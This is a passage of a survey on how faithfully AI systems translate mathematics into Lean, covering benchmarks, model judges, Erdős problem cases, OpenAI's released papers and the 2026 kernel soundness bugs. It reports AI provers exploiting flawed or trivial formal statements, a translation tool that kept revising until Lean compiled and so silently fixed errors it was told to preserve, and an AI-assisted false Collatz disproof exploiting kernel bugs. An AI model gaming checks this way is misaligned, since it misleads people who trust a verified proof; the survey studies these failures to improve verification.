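Hypotheses can also be consistent but leave only a trivial case. A Lean library for statistical learning had a theorem about random gains whose expected value in each round, given everything known beforehand, is zero. The first version also required each gain to be known before its round began. A gain known in advance equals its expected value, so the theorem covered only sequences in which every gain is zero. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traced the repair to a code change titled "Fix vacuity in empirical-Bernstein CS".

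Provers readily find gaps between a formal statement and the intended claim. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a Mathlib maintainer warned that the prover Aristotle "is happy to exploit bugs in your formalizations". The maintainer added that a very short proof of a difficult problem may mean Aristotle has found a contradiction in the assumptions.

Other misstatements come from the library's conventions. Division by zero has no value in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's functions must return something for every input, and Mathlib sets the result to 0. The statement `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0` is therefore provable with `x` equal to 0, although no real number has a reciprocal of zero. Division of natural numbers rounds down to a whole number. In *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (2026), Rivin reports that seven language models all failed to state a theorem about evenly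 spread sequences. Their most common mistake was to compute the share of the first $n$ terms that fall in an interval by dividing one natural number by another, which always gives 0 or 1.

In Rivin's benchmark, a model that judged the translations recorded 733 faults, including 238 wrong conclusions, 118 missing hypotheses, 96 wrong types and 74 extra hypotheses. Only eight faults were in the order or direction of quantifiers.

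### Aristotle and the Pólya–Szegő problems

*From 2.8% to 100%* (January 2026), a report on Rivin's project, announced that Aristotle had verified all 80 of the Pólya–Szegő problems submitted to it. Another model had written rough Lean statements, which Aristotle corrected and then proved. The 100% figure counted files that Lean accepted, without checking whether the corrected statements still matched the book.

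Rivin published such a check in March, on 823 problems. Aristotle produced a complete, compiled proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formalizations were semantically correct. So for between 30% and 33% of the problems, or roughly 250 to 270, the compiled proof did not establish the book's claim.

Rivin's description of these as proofs of a different theorem fits only some of them. In two of the three examples in the post, Aristotle proved supporting lemmas but never stated the main theorem. A program can catch that failure by requiring the file to contain a theorem with a fixed statement, as AlphaProof Nexus does. The missing uniqueness claim in the weighing problem is harder to catch, because the file does contain a finished theorem about the right subject.

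Rivin does not name the judge of the 823 problems. The benchmark report, published three days earlier, used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a smaller set, so a model probably judged the larger set too. Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the seven translators it graded, and it could be too strict. The claim in one problem was that every convergent sequence has a subsequence whose terms are the partial sums of an absolutely convergent series. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote instead that the gaps between successive terms of the subsequence have a finite total. The judge marked this translation only partly correct, although Rivin notes that the two statements are mathematically equivalent.

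The problems came from a scan of the book, and in the smaller set 64 of 317 had garbled text or a solution to a different problem. If the larger set had similar faults, some of the errors may not have been Aristotle's. Rivin also offers a competing system, which scored 97.4% on the same test. The audit is still good evidence that a compile rate can greatly overstate how many theorems state the intended claim, but the one-third figure is rough.

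### Silent correction

A translator can also be unfaithful by repairing a mistake. Cornish and colleagues distinguish two failures that Lean can expose:

- Error induction turns a correct claim into a false formal statement.
- Silent correction turns an incorrect claim into a true formal statement.

Silently correcting an error may do no harm when the aim is to prove a theorem by any route, but it defeats the purpose when Lean is supposed to check somebody's argument. ChatGPT did this when it replaced the wrong factors of a cubic polynomial with the right ones.

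FaithformBench measures both failures without needing a human translation to compare against:

1. Cornish and colleagues took 1,179 AI-written solutions that human experts had found free of errors, to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. They split these into 12,784 steps, each with the earlier steps it relies on.
2. GPT-5.2 made a small change to every step to render it false.
3. Eight AI systems translated both versions of each step into Lean statements.
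4. A proving model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove and to refute every statement.

A refuted translation of an original step is a case of error induction, and a proved translation of an altered step is a case of silent correction. If there are $N$ pairs, with $e$ cases of error induction, $s$ silent corrections and $m$ failures to produce a valid statement, then

$$\frac{e + s + m}{2N}$$

is a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations. The true share may be higher because the prover misses some proofs, and because a translation can change the meaning of a claim without changing whether it is true. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could score perfectly by writing $0 = 0$ for every correct step and $0 = 1$ for every incorrect one.

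The bound also assumes that the altered steps are false. Three models judged 97.8% of them false, and human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

All four specialized translators often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which turned the fewest correct steps into false statements, made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models made silent corrections much less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overall rates of detected failure. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training on correct Lean proofs teaches a specialized translator to produce provable statements, even when the original is wrong. This fits their results, but the general-purpose models were also much larger, so training may not be the whole explanation.

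Models are even less faithful when they translate a whole proof. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to competition problems and their solutions, each changing a number, reversing a symbol or deleting the reasons for a step. Seven models then translated the edited text, and a judge recorded whether each output followed the edit or reverted to the original. In one solution, the edit changed "Rewrite 4 as $2^2$" to "Rewrite 4 as $5^2$", but the model ProofBridge still wrote `4 = 2 ^ 2`.

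When the edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, five of the seven models followed it 6.3% of the time on average, leaving aside outputs that matched neither version. The other two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, were designed for translating proofs and followed 41.8% and 26.1% of the edits. Every model followed edits to the theorem's statement more often than edits to its proof. On the miniF2F problems, for example, ProofBridge followed about 79% of the edits to numbers in statements and 39% of those in proofs.

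Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best systems on FaithformBench, but in Gui and colleagues' study it reverted over 90% of the number and symbol edits in proofs. The difference is probably due to the task. FaithformBench asks only for a statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, so a false statement compiles as easily as a true one. Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles, and Lean rejects a faithful translation of a false step unless it leaves a gap. They acknowledge that different instructions might produce more faithful translations.

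The best human evidence on silent correction comes from a linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean, checks each step and returns feedback in ordinary language. Two researchers who knew the course reviewed the proofs and translations from 23 study sessions, and the instructor settled their disagreements. They found that the tool had translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) unfaithfully.

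In 12 cases the cause was the tool's use of Lean. For instance, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose sizes do not fit. Lean rejects such a product as ill-typed, so no statement containing it can compile. The tool kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which fixed the student's mistake even though the tool was instructed to preserve mistakes. Any system that retries until its translation compiles is prone to the same error. For some incorrect claims, no faithful translation compiles, so the system can avoid the error only by refusing to translate them.

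### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These results can't be combined into one error rate for translation into Lean because the studies count different things. Guo and colleagues count single steps of student proofs, while Rivin counts whole textbook problems, which have more places for errors. Gui and colleagues count responses to planted errors, which are weak evidence of how often a model mistranslates ordinary text.

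Success rates for similar models on similar problems can differ greatly depending on the counting method. Rivin's benchmark report gives GPT-5.4 a success rate of 38.3%, while the post on 823 problems gives it 85.2%. The lower figure counts 122 missing outputs as failures, though they were most likely missing because the model's service timed out or returned an error. Of the 100 translations GPT-5.4 did produce, the judge marked 85 correct.

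Judges also apply different standards. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* counts any added hypothesis as a divergence. By that standard, a model judged 54%, 73% and 82% of the statements from three systems to be faithful, though a more lenient judge might have accepted some of the rest.

The measured error rate can also depend on when a study takes its sample. FaithformBench examines translations before anyone knows which are provable, whereas most of the formalizations in Rivin's audit came with a finished proof. Trivialized statements are easier to prove, so the two samples can have very different error rates. None of these studies measures the share of misstatements among the few hard statements that a search on open problems proves, which is the most important rate for such a search.

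### How automated tests of faithfulness work

Human review is slow, so most projects use one of three automated tests.

In back-translation, a model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the original, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. The person doesn't need to know Lean. In the LeanSide study, students read back-translations of their own steps and agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. The students knew exactly what they had meant, which is an advantage most readers lack.

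A model judge reads the original and the Lean statement side by side. Its instructions often require it to break the claim into parts, because a single overall verdict can hide where the two versions differ. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), the judge must match each condition and conclusion in turn, then look for missing conditions. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison, with 4,982 links between individual phrases and the matching pieces of Lean across 460 statement pairs.

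In the third test, a prover tries to show that the candidate is equivalent to a trusted formal version, or that it has the consequences it should. Where no trusted version exists, developers tend to use model judges instead. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research mathematics, tests equivalence by proof during training. Its final evaluation has no trusted Lean version, so a candidate must pass four separate judgments by language models.

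Mohammad and Sheikh compared these approaches on about 2,100 statements, more than half of which contained errors that a program had planted by fixed rules. They set each test so that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful statements, then measured how many of the misstated ones it caught:

| Test | All errors | Quantifiers | Hypotheses | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag statements that a prover cannot prove | 41.2% | 46% | 62% | 18% |
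| Back-translation | 58.9% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| Model judge | 63.3% | 74% | 67% | 42% |
| Logical probes | 89.6% | 94% | 93% | 66% |

Mohammad and Sheikh designed their logical probes to detect the same kinds of error that they planted, which gave the probes an advantage. The probes also did well on 384 statements that an AI translator wrote and two experts labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the experts' labels was 0.77 for the probes and 0.58 for the model judge, and the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.81. Errors of type were hard for every method to detect.

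Newer models judge better but still make many mistakes. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 statements from 18 real Lean projects, including work on the Poincaré conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem, along with the definitions needed to interpret them. Of the 197 statements, 110 did not match the intended claim. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly. Its other reported score implies that it missed 18 of the 110 misaligned statements and wrongly rejected 16 of the 87 aligned ones. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied most of the labels used as correct answers, and a person decided only the cases where it was unsure. If Astra mislabeled a statement and Sol made the same mistake, the benchmark would count Sol's answer as correct.

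A judge of this quality helps much less after a search than before it. Suppose 10% of statements are misstated before the search. If the judge passes 16% of those and 82% of the faithful ones, only about 2% of the statements it passes are misstated. But after the search in the invented project with 100 research problems, 74% of the proved statements were misstated, and the same judge would reduce that share only to about 36%.

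### Where judged fitness returns

An exact check of proofs removes judgment from one part of a search, but judgment returns as soon as the system also has to choose the statement. *FormalEvolve* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) applies evolutionary search to this choice. For each problem, it keeps an archive of Lean statements that compile, and a language model rewrites them, edits them or combines them. A statement's fitness is

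$$s = C\,(1 + J),$$

where $C$ is 1 if Lean compiles the statement and $J$ is 1 if a model judge considers it faithful. A statement that does not compile scores 0 and stays out of the archive. Every statement in the archive therefore scores 1 or 2, and only the judge's verdict separates them.

The chance of choosing a statement as a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{\sigma(10z)}{1 + 1.05\,n}.$$

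Here $n is the number of times the search has used the statement, and $z$ is the distance of its score from the archive's median, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. While the judge has approved fewer than half of the statements, an unused approved statement is twice as likely to become a parent as an unused rejected one. Once the judge has approved half or more, rejected statements get a weight of almost zero, so the search builds almost entirely on approved ones.

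With 100 model calls per problem, FormalEvolve found at least one statement that compiled and passed the judge for 84.9% of the problems in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, and 58.0% of those in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. These rates measure approval by a model and could overstate how often the translations are faithful. If a judge passes 16% of misstated candidates and its mistakes are independent, it would pass at least one of ten such candidates about 83% of the time. FormalEvolve can also show the judge's objections to the model that revises a rejected statement, which may help the revised statement pass without being faithful. Lu and colleagues checked some of the results by hand to calibrate the judge.

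FormalEvolve then passes a variety of approved statements to a prover. Faithful versions of the same theorem can differ greatly in how hard they are to prove, so having several raises the chance that the prover succeeds with one. This adds a second selection effect, because if the judge has let a trivialized version through, the prover is most likely to prove that one.

*MathForm* (2026) describes another translation system and uses the same judging prompt to filter the training data, supply part of the reward and evaluate the finished system. If the prompt leads the judge to overlook some kind of error, training can reward that error and the evaluation will not reveal it, though a separate judge or a sample checked by experts could.

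Judged scores can still make Lean more useful when the alternative is to rely on a judge alone. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean to find the first mistake in a proof written in ordinary language. Their system translates individual steps into Lean, and a model scores each translation from 0 to 1 for its premises ($p$), its conclusion ($q$) and its overall meaning ($h$). The combined score is

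$$\sqrt{p\,q}\;h.$$

If a translation preserves all the premises but scores 0.25 for its conclusion and 0.8 for its overall meaning, it gets 0.4. The system revises translations that score too low, and gives weight to Lean's verdict only if the translation seems faithful. On 350 olympiad problems, it located the first error, or correctly found none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. Lean checks each translated step exactly, but a model still judges whether the translation is faithful enough to rely on the result.

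## Case reports: Lean proofs that established something other than the announced claim

Since November 2025, several announcements have paired a mathematical result with a Lean proof of something slightly different. In each case below, the kernel worked correctly, but the statement it checked did not match the problem, paper or argument that people associated with the proof.

### Erdős problem 124: the easier of two questions

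Erdős problem 124 is about sums of powers. Choose whole numbers $3 \leq d_1 < \dots < d_r$, called bases, such that

$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \geq 1.$$

For a base $d$, let $P_k(d)$ be the set of all sums of distinct powers from the list $d^k, d^{k+1}, d^{k+2}, \dots$, including the empty sum 0. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number $n$ has the form

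$$n = a_1 + \dots + a_r \quad \text{with each } a_i \text{ in } P_k(d_i).$$

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked this in 1996 for every $k \geq 1$, provided the bases have no common divisor greater than 1. In 1997 Erdős alone published a version with $k = 0$ and without that condition. Formal Conjectures has a Lean statement of each in its entry for the problem, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*. The easier statement uses `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0`, and the harder one replaces the 0 with any nonzero `k` and adds the condition on divisors.

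In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran the Lean prover Aristotle on the version with $k = 0$, and it produced a complete proof. This version has a short solution because every base contributes the power $d^0 = 1$:

1. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, keeping repeats. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
2. By a standard lemma, every whole number is a sum of entries from such a list if each entry is at most 1 more than the total of the entries before it.
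3. Take any entry $y$ greater than 1. For each base $d$, let $d^m$ be its smallest power that is at least $y$. The powers of $d$ below $y$ add up to $(d^m - 1)/(d - 1)$, which is at least $(y-1)/(d-1)$.
4. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least $y - 1$, because the fractions $1/(d_i - 1)$ add up to at least 1. The lemma therefore applies, and every whole number has the required form.

With $k = 1$, the three 1s disappear from the list. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the same calculation now guarantees a total of only $y - 4$, which is 3 less than the lemma needs. Some small numbers, such as 5 and 8, are no longer sums of entries, and the hard part is showing that such gaps eventually stop. The condition on divisors also becomes necessary, because if 3 divided every base, for example, every sum would be a multiple of 3.

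Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, told the Lean community on 30 November that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 "all by itself". Within an hour, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right and that nobody had already published a solution. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source. But it appeared to have no bearing on the harder question in the 1996 paper. Bloom thought the solved version was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that many people had seriously thought about it, although it had been open for nearly 30 years.

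The Lean statement therefore matched the question as Erdős worded it in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and accidentally left out a condition, in which case the error predated the Lean code by nearly three decades.

Alexeev accepted that Aristotle had solved "a" version of the problem but not "the" version, and supported a plan to keep the problem open by changing its statement on the website. In May 2026, Google DeepMind listed the easier version as solved by Alexeev using Aristotle, and the harder version as a conjecture.

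### Erdős problem 728: a missing upper bound

Erdős problem 728, from a paper by Erdős, Graham, Ruzsa and Straus, concerns how large the gap $k = a + b - n$ can be if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,k!$. On the problems website, the question was whether the gap could exceed $C \log n$ when $a$ and $b$ are both larger than $\varepsilon n$, for a small constant $\varepsilon$.

That wording allows a trivial one-line answer. Let $a = n$. Then $k = b$, so $a!\,b!$ equals $n!\,k!$ and therefore divides it. Since $b$ can be any number above $\varepsilon n$, the gap can be far larger than $C \log n$.

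A revised Lean statement also requires the gap to be less than $C' \log n$, for a constant $C' > C$. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the entry that contains it, notes that the website's version was trivial without such a limit. The limit rules out $a = n$ once $n$ is large, because $\varepsilon n$ is then greater than $C' \log n$. Some small cases still qualify, such as $n = a = 10$ and $b = 3$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C = 1$ and $C' = 2$, where the gap of 3 lies between $C \log n \approx 2.3$ and $C' \log n \approx 4.6$.

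The theorem that Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, presents closes this loophole too. For any $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and $0 < \varepsilon < 1/2$, there are infinitely many triples $(a, b, n)$ such that $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ and

$$\varepsilon n \leq a, b \leq (1-\varepsilon)n, \qquad C_1 \log n < a + b - n < C_2 \log n.$$

The upper limit on $a$ excludes $a = n$ for every $n$, large or small. The proof takes four main steps:

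1. Set $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m + k$. The condition then says that the binomial coefficient $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$. For $m = 3$ and $k = 2$, for instance, 10 divides 20, and correspondingly $5!\,3! = 720$ divides $6!\,2! = 1440$.
2. Check one prime $p$ at a time. The number of times $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when $m$ is added to itself in base $p$. It is enough that none of the numbers $m+1, \dots, m+k$ is divisible by $p$ more times than that.
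3. If $p > 2k$, this always holds. Should $p^J$ divide one of those numbers, the last $J$ digits of $m$ in base $p$ must all be large, and each of them forces a carry.
4. For smaller primes, choose $m$ from the range between a large number $M$ and $2M$, with $k$ close to $c \log M$ for some $c$ between $C_1$ and $C_2$. Most $m$ have many large digits, and few are followed closely by a number divisible by an unusually high power of $p$. A count of the exceptions for all these primes shows that they cannot fill the range, so some $m$ works for every prime at once.

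Forum participants on the website had worked out what the original authors probably meant. Kevin Barreto then used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove the stricter version on 4 January 2026, and a second AI system, Aristotle, to translate the proof into Lean, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Tao, a mathematician who took part in the forum, wrote that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after feedback on an initial attempt, and "in the spirit of the problem" as the community had reconstructed it.

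Later readers found that the methods closely resembled those in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then wrote a short note showing that his methods also solve the problem. The resemblance affects how original the AI's argument was, but not whether it answers the reconstructed question.

### OpenAI's 722 papers: code that leaves out the main theorem

The Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 papers often does not prove the main theorem of the paper it accompanies, although readers will probably assume that it does. Buzzard, on Xena, counts 290 results with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not even state the main theorem.

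One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. It concerns local rings, algebraic objects that describe a shape near a single point. Each has a multiplicity, a whole number that is 1 at a smooth point and usually larger at an irregular one, such as 2 where two curves cross. Lech conjectured that a flat extension, a well-behaved way of extending one local ring to another, cannot decrease the multiplicity. The paper claims to prove this in all cases, including every dimension and characteristic.

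The main statement in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard, who pointed out the difference, calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement". But even if the corollary is stated perfectly in Lean, its checked proof does not prove the conjecture, which still rests on the written argument.

According to Buzzard, OpenAI said only that certain Lean code went with certain papers, not that the code proved every main theorem. His impression is that the company released them while some of the translations were still incomplete. Rivin's audit of Aristotle found a similar gap, with supporting lemmas proved but the main theorem missing.

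A mathematician posting on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for OpenAI's document on the homotopy hypothesis, a proposed correspondence between spaces and a kind of higher-dimensional algebra, has the same gap. It may be one of Buzzard's 38.

Some formal statements are so long that nobody yet knows whether they match the intended claim. Buzzard's example is the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all finite groups are built. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. The file containing the Lean statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions the statement depends on. These definitions cover, among other things, the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. Buzzard has not met anyone who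 claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That evidence is stronger against some errors than others. If a definition described the wrong sporadic group, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and no proof of it could pass a sound kernel. But if a definition admitted extra groups, the statement would be weaker and might still be provable. A person would have to read the definitions to rule that out.

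A week after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that reactions ranged from excitement to frustration. They support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would waste resources at best and more likely do lasting damage.

### Navier–Stokes: a checked theorem and a different written proof

OpenAI also published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The code repository describes its contents as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" that paper and a companion paper. The Lean proof covers the results but departs from the paper's arguments, so it is not enough to show that those arguments are correct.

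The cubic polynomial example showed that a valid Lean proof establishes a faithfully stated theorem even if the written proof contains an error. To certify the written proof as well, someone would have to show that its lemmas and the steps between them correspond to checked ones in the Lean proof.

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example in which the written proof and the Lean proof are both correct but different. The theorem says that if a matrix $A$ is symmetric (unchanged when its rows and columns are swapped), the diagonal entries of $A^2$ have a non-negative sum. Their written proof changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal becomes 0. ChatGPT, asked to put this proof into Lean, skipped the change of coordinates and used symmetry to show directly that the sum equals $\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2$, which cannot be negative. Lean accepted that proof, but this does not verify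 the coordinate argument.

The differences in the Navier–Stokes work are of the same kind, on a much larger scale. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an operator $N$ that measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction on a torus, a flat square with opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function $F$ whose average is 0, the operator $N^{-1}$ recovers the function with average 0 whose rate of change is $F$. The paper and the closest Lean theorem bound the size of the result and its first $m$ derivatives differently:

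$$\text{paper:}\ \ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean:}\ \ \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

To get $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper requires $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, and the Lean theorem requires $m+5$. $F$ can be split into waves, each with a frequency $k$ that is a pair of whole numbers. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency $k$ has strength at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Applying $N^{-1}$ can multiply this by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by about $|k|^m$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The number of frequencies of size about $r$ grows in proportion to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $1/r^2$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses a general lemma that requires one more derivative and leaves $|k|^{-4}$.

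The Lean estimate is weaker than the paper's, but this does not show that the paper's estimate is wrong. The functions involved are smooth, so a fifth derivative is always available, and the Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the stronger bound. However, it does not check Lemma 8.6 as printed. A mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative estimate elsewhere would have to rely on the paper's argument or prove it again.

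In another part of the proof, the bounds differ in a way that makes them hard to compare. To show that two solutions are the same, the paper takes their difference $w$ and bounds a quantity called the pressure flux within a region of radius about $R$. Its bound is

$$C_T\left(\frac{\sqrt{B_R}\,(1 + B_R)}{R} + \frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),$$

where $B_R$ measures the size of $w$ in the region and $C_T$ does not depend on $R$. The Lean bound is

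$$C_T\left(\frac{(1 + \sqrt{B_R})(1 + R\,A_R)}{R^2} + \frac{B_R^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),$$

where $A_R$ measures how sharply $w$ varies. The last terms agree, but the others do not. The paper does bound $B_R$ in terms of $A_R$, but removing $A_R$ from the Lean bound would require an inequality in the opposite direction.

This difference arises because the two proofs use different methods. The paper cites a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that relate pressure to velocity. The Lean proof instead uses a version that is easier to prove, along with an inequality that introduces the derivative of $w$. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper's result allows exceptions at a negligible set of moments.

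Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the two proofs by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, reported each discrepancy after about three minutes. The prompts named the passage and said the researchers suspected a mistranslation, so the test shows less about how well the model would find such differences on its own. After a preliminary examination, the researchers also expect substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's work on the related Euler equations, though they do not document any.

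They conclude that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but that the written Navier–Stokes proof still needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Replacing it with an English translation of the Lean proof would not remove the need for review, because someone would still have to check that the new text follows the Lean proof.

For problem 728, a person did much of this work. The Lean proof came before the write-up, and Sothanaphan gives a table matching the lemmas in the text with their counterparts in the Lean file. He also notes where the two proofs differ, including one lemma that the Lean proof uses and the written proof does not need. A referee can use the table to see where to compare the two arguments and which steps have a checked counterpart, though it is not a mechanical guarantee. Making such a table for a Lean development as large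 as the Navier–Stokes one would take far more work.

### From individual cases to a rate

A single well-documented case proves that a kind of failure happens but doesn't show how common it is. A mismatch becomes public only when someone compares the formal statement with the claim and reports a difference. Famous results quickly attract readers who do this, as problem 124 did, while a mismatch in an obscure paper may never be found. The known cases could therefore overrepresent famous problems and be a small part of the total.

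Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a similar difficulty in measuring how well AI solves open problems, since people announce successes but seldom failures. They therefore fixed a list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom had chosen from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Five AI systems each attempted every problem in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, solving about two problems and failing on about 66, which a list of its successes alone would not have shown.

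Buzzard counted 38 cases out of 290 in the OpenAI release where the code leaves out the main theorem. This is not a rate of misstatement, because the other 252 or so statements could still contain subtler errors. The count also covers only one company's release, which may have gone out before the formalizations were finished.

To measure how often accepted proofs miss the intended claim, researchers would need to choose a set of formal statements before the search begins and record every one the system settles. Experts would then compare each settled statement with the original claim, including statements nobody had reason to doubt.

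## Tests of the checker itself: bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several bugs that let Lean's kernel accept proofs of false statements. An accepted proof supports the intended claim only if the checker is sound, and for years people had worried little about its soundness. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few such bugs before strong models became good at finding them.

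The risk depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, so the output of an AI search needs the stricter checks.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

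On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. The older nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because the part the official kernel ignored contained an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

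Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, Bailey's program, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix one hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. They warned in the release notes that the bug also affected Comparator, the program Eureka uses to check submissions (Lean, 2026).

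Kumar meant the disproof as a demonstration. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, he used it to publicize his company, which relies on a different, formally verified checker that he helped write. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could see the cheat.

Exploiting the bug required metaprogramming, in which a Lean file runs its own program while Lean processes the file. Such a program can send a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the earlier stages of Lean that would have rejected it. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided. An attacker could also alter Lean's compiled files or its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without relying on any other part of Lean.

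Kumar's bug was the second kernel bug fixed that week. The first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, was fixed in a release on 22 July. It was less serious because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect Comparator, because Comparator rechecks the proof in a separate process.

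### The August bug hunt

The developers then searched for more faults with help from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, using an AI model specialized in cybersecurity that found further programming mistakes in the kernel. De Moura lists six corrections. Selsam next used OpenAI's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`, which a release on 21 August fixed. Three days later, de Moura published a second postmortem, on the wider search.

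Two of the three faults were in the kernel. In one, the kernel's check for whether two expressions were equal could give a result that depended on earlier comparisons. In the other, a test for whether an expression is a proposition gave the wrong answer for some malformed expressions. The third was a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, all three required deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone checking a proof from an untrusted source, but not to someone who only compiles their own ordinary code.

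The hunt also tested how much protection a second checker gives:

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a type definition (the Collatz disproof) | The older version did, because of its own bug |
| Further programming mistakes found with OpenAI's model | No |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier comparisons | No, in either of two exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions | Yes |
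| Memory fault in the runtime | No |

nanoda and the official kernel share no code, yet both accepted the false proof based on the test for propositions. The developers believe that lean4lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean, did not have that fault. But lean4lean did have the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because Carneiro had copied the official kernel's handling of those definitions.

Two checkers therefore give less protection than they would if their errors were independent. In that case, if each accepted one false proof in 1,000, both would accept only one in a million. A second checker still makes an attack harder, but programmers who implement the same complicated rules can make the same mistake, and an attacker can combine two different mistakes in one proof.

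### Paulson's case against large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blames the Collatz episode partly on the design of systems like Lean. He makes two objections in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026).

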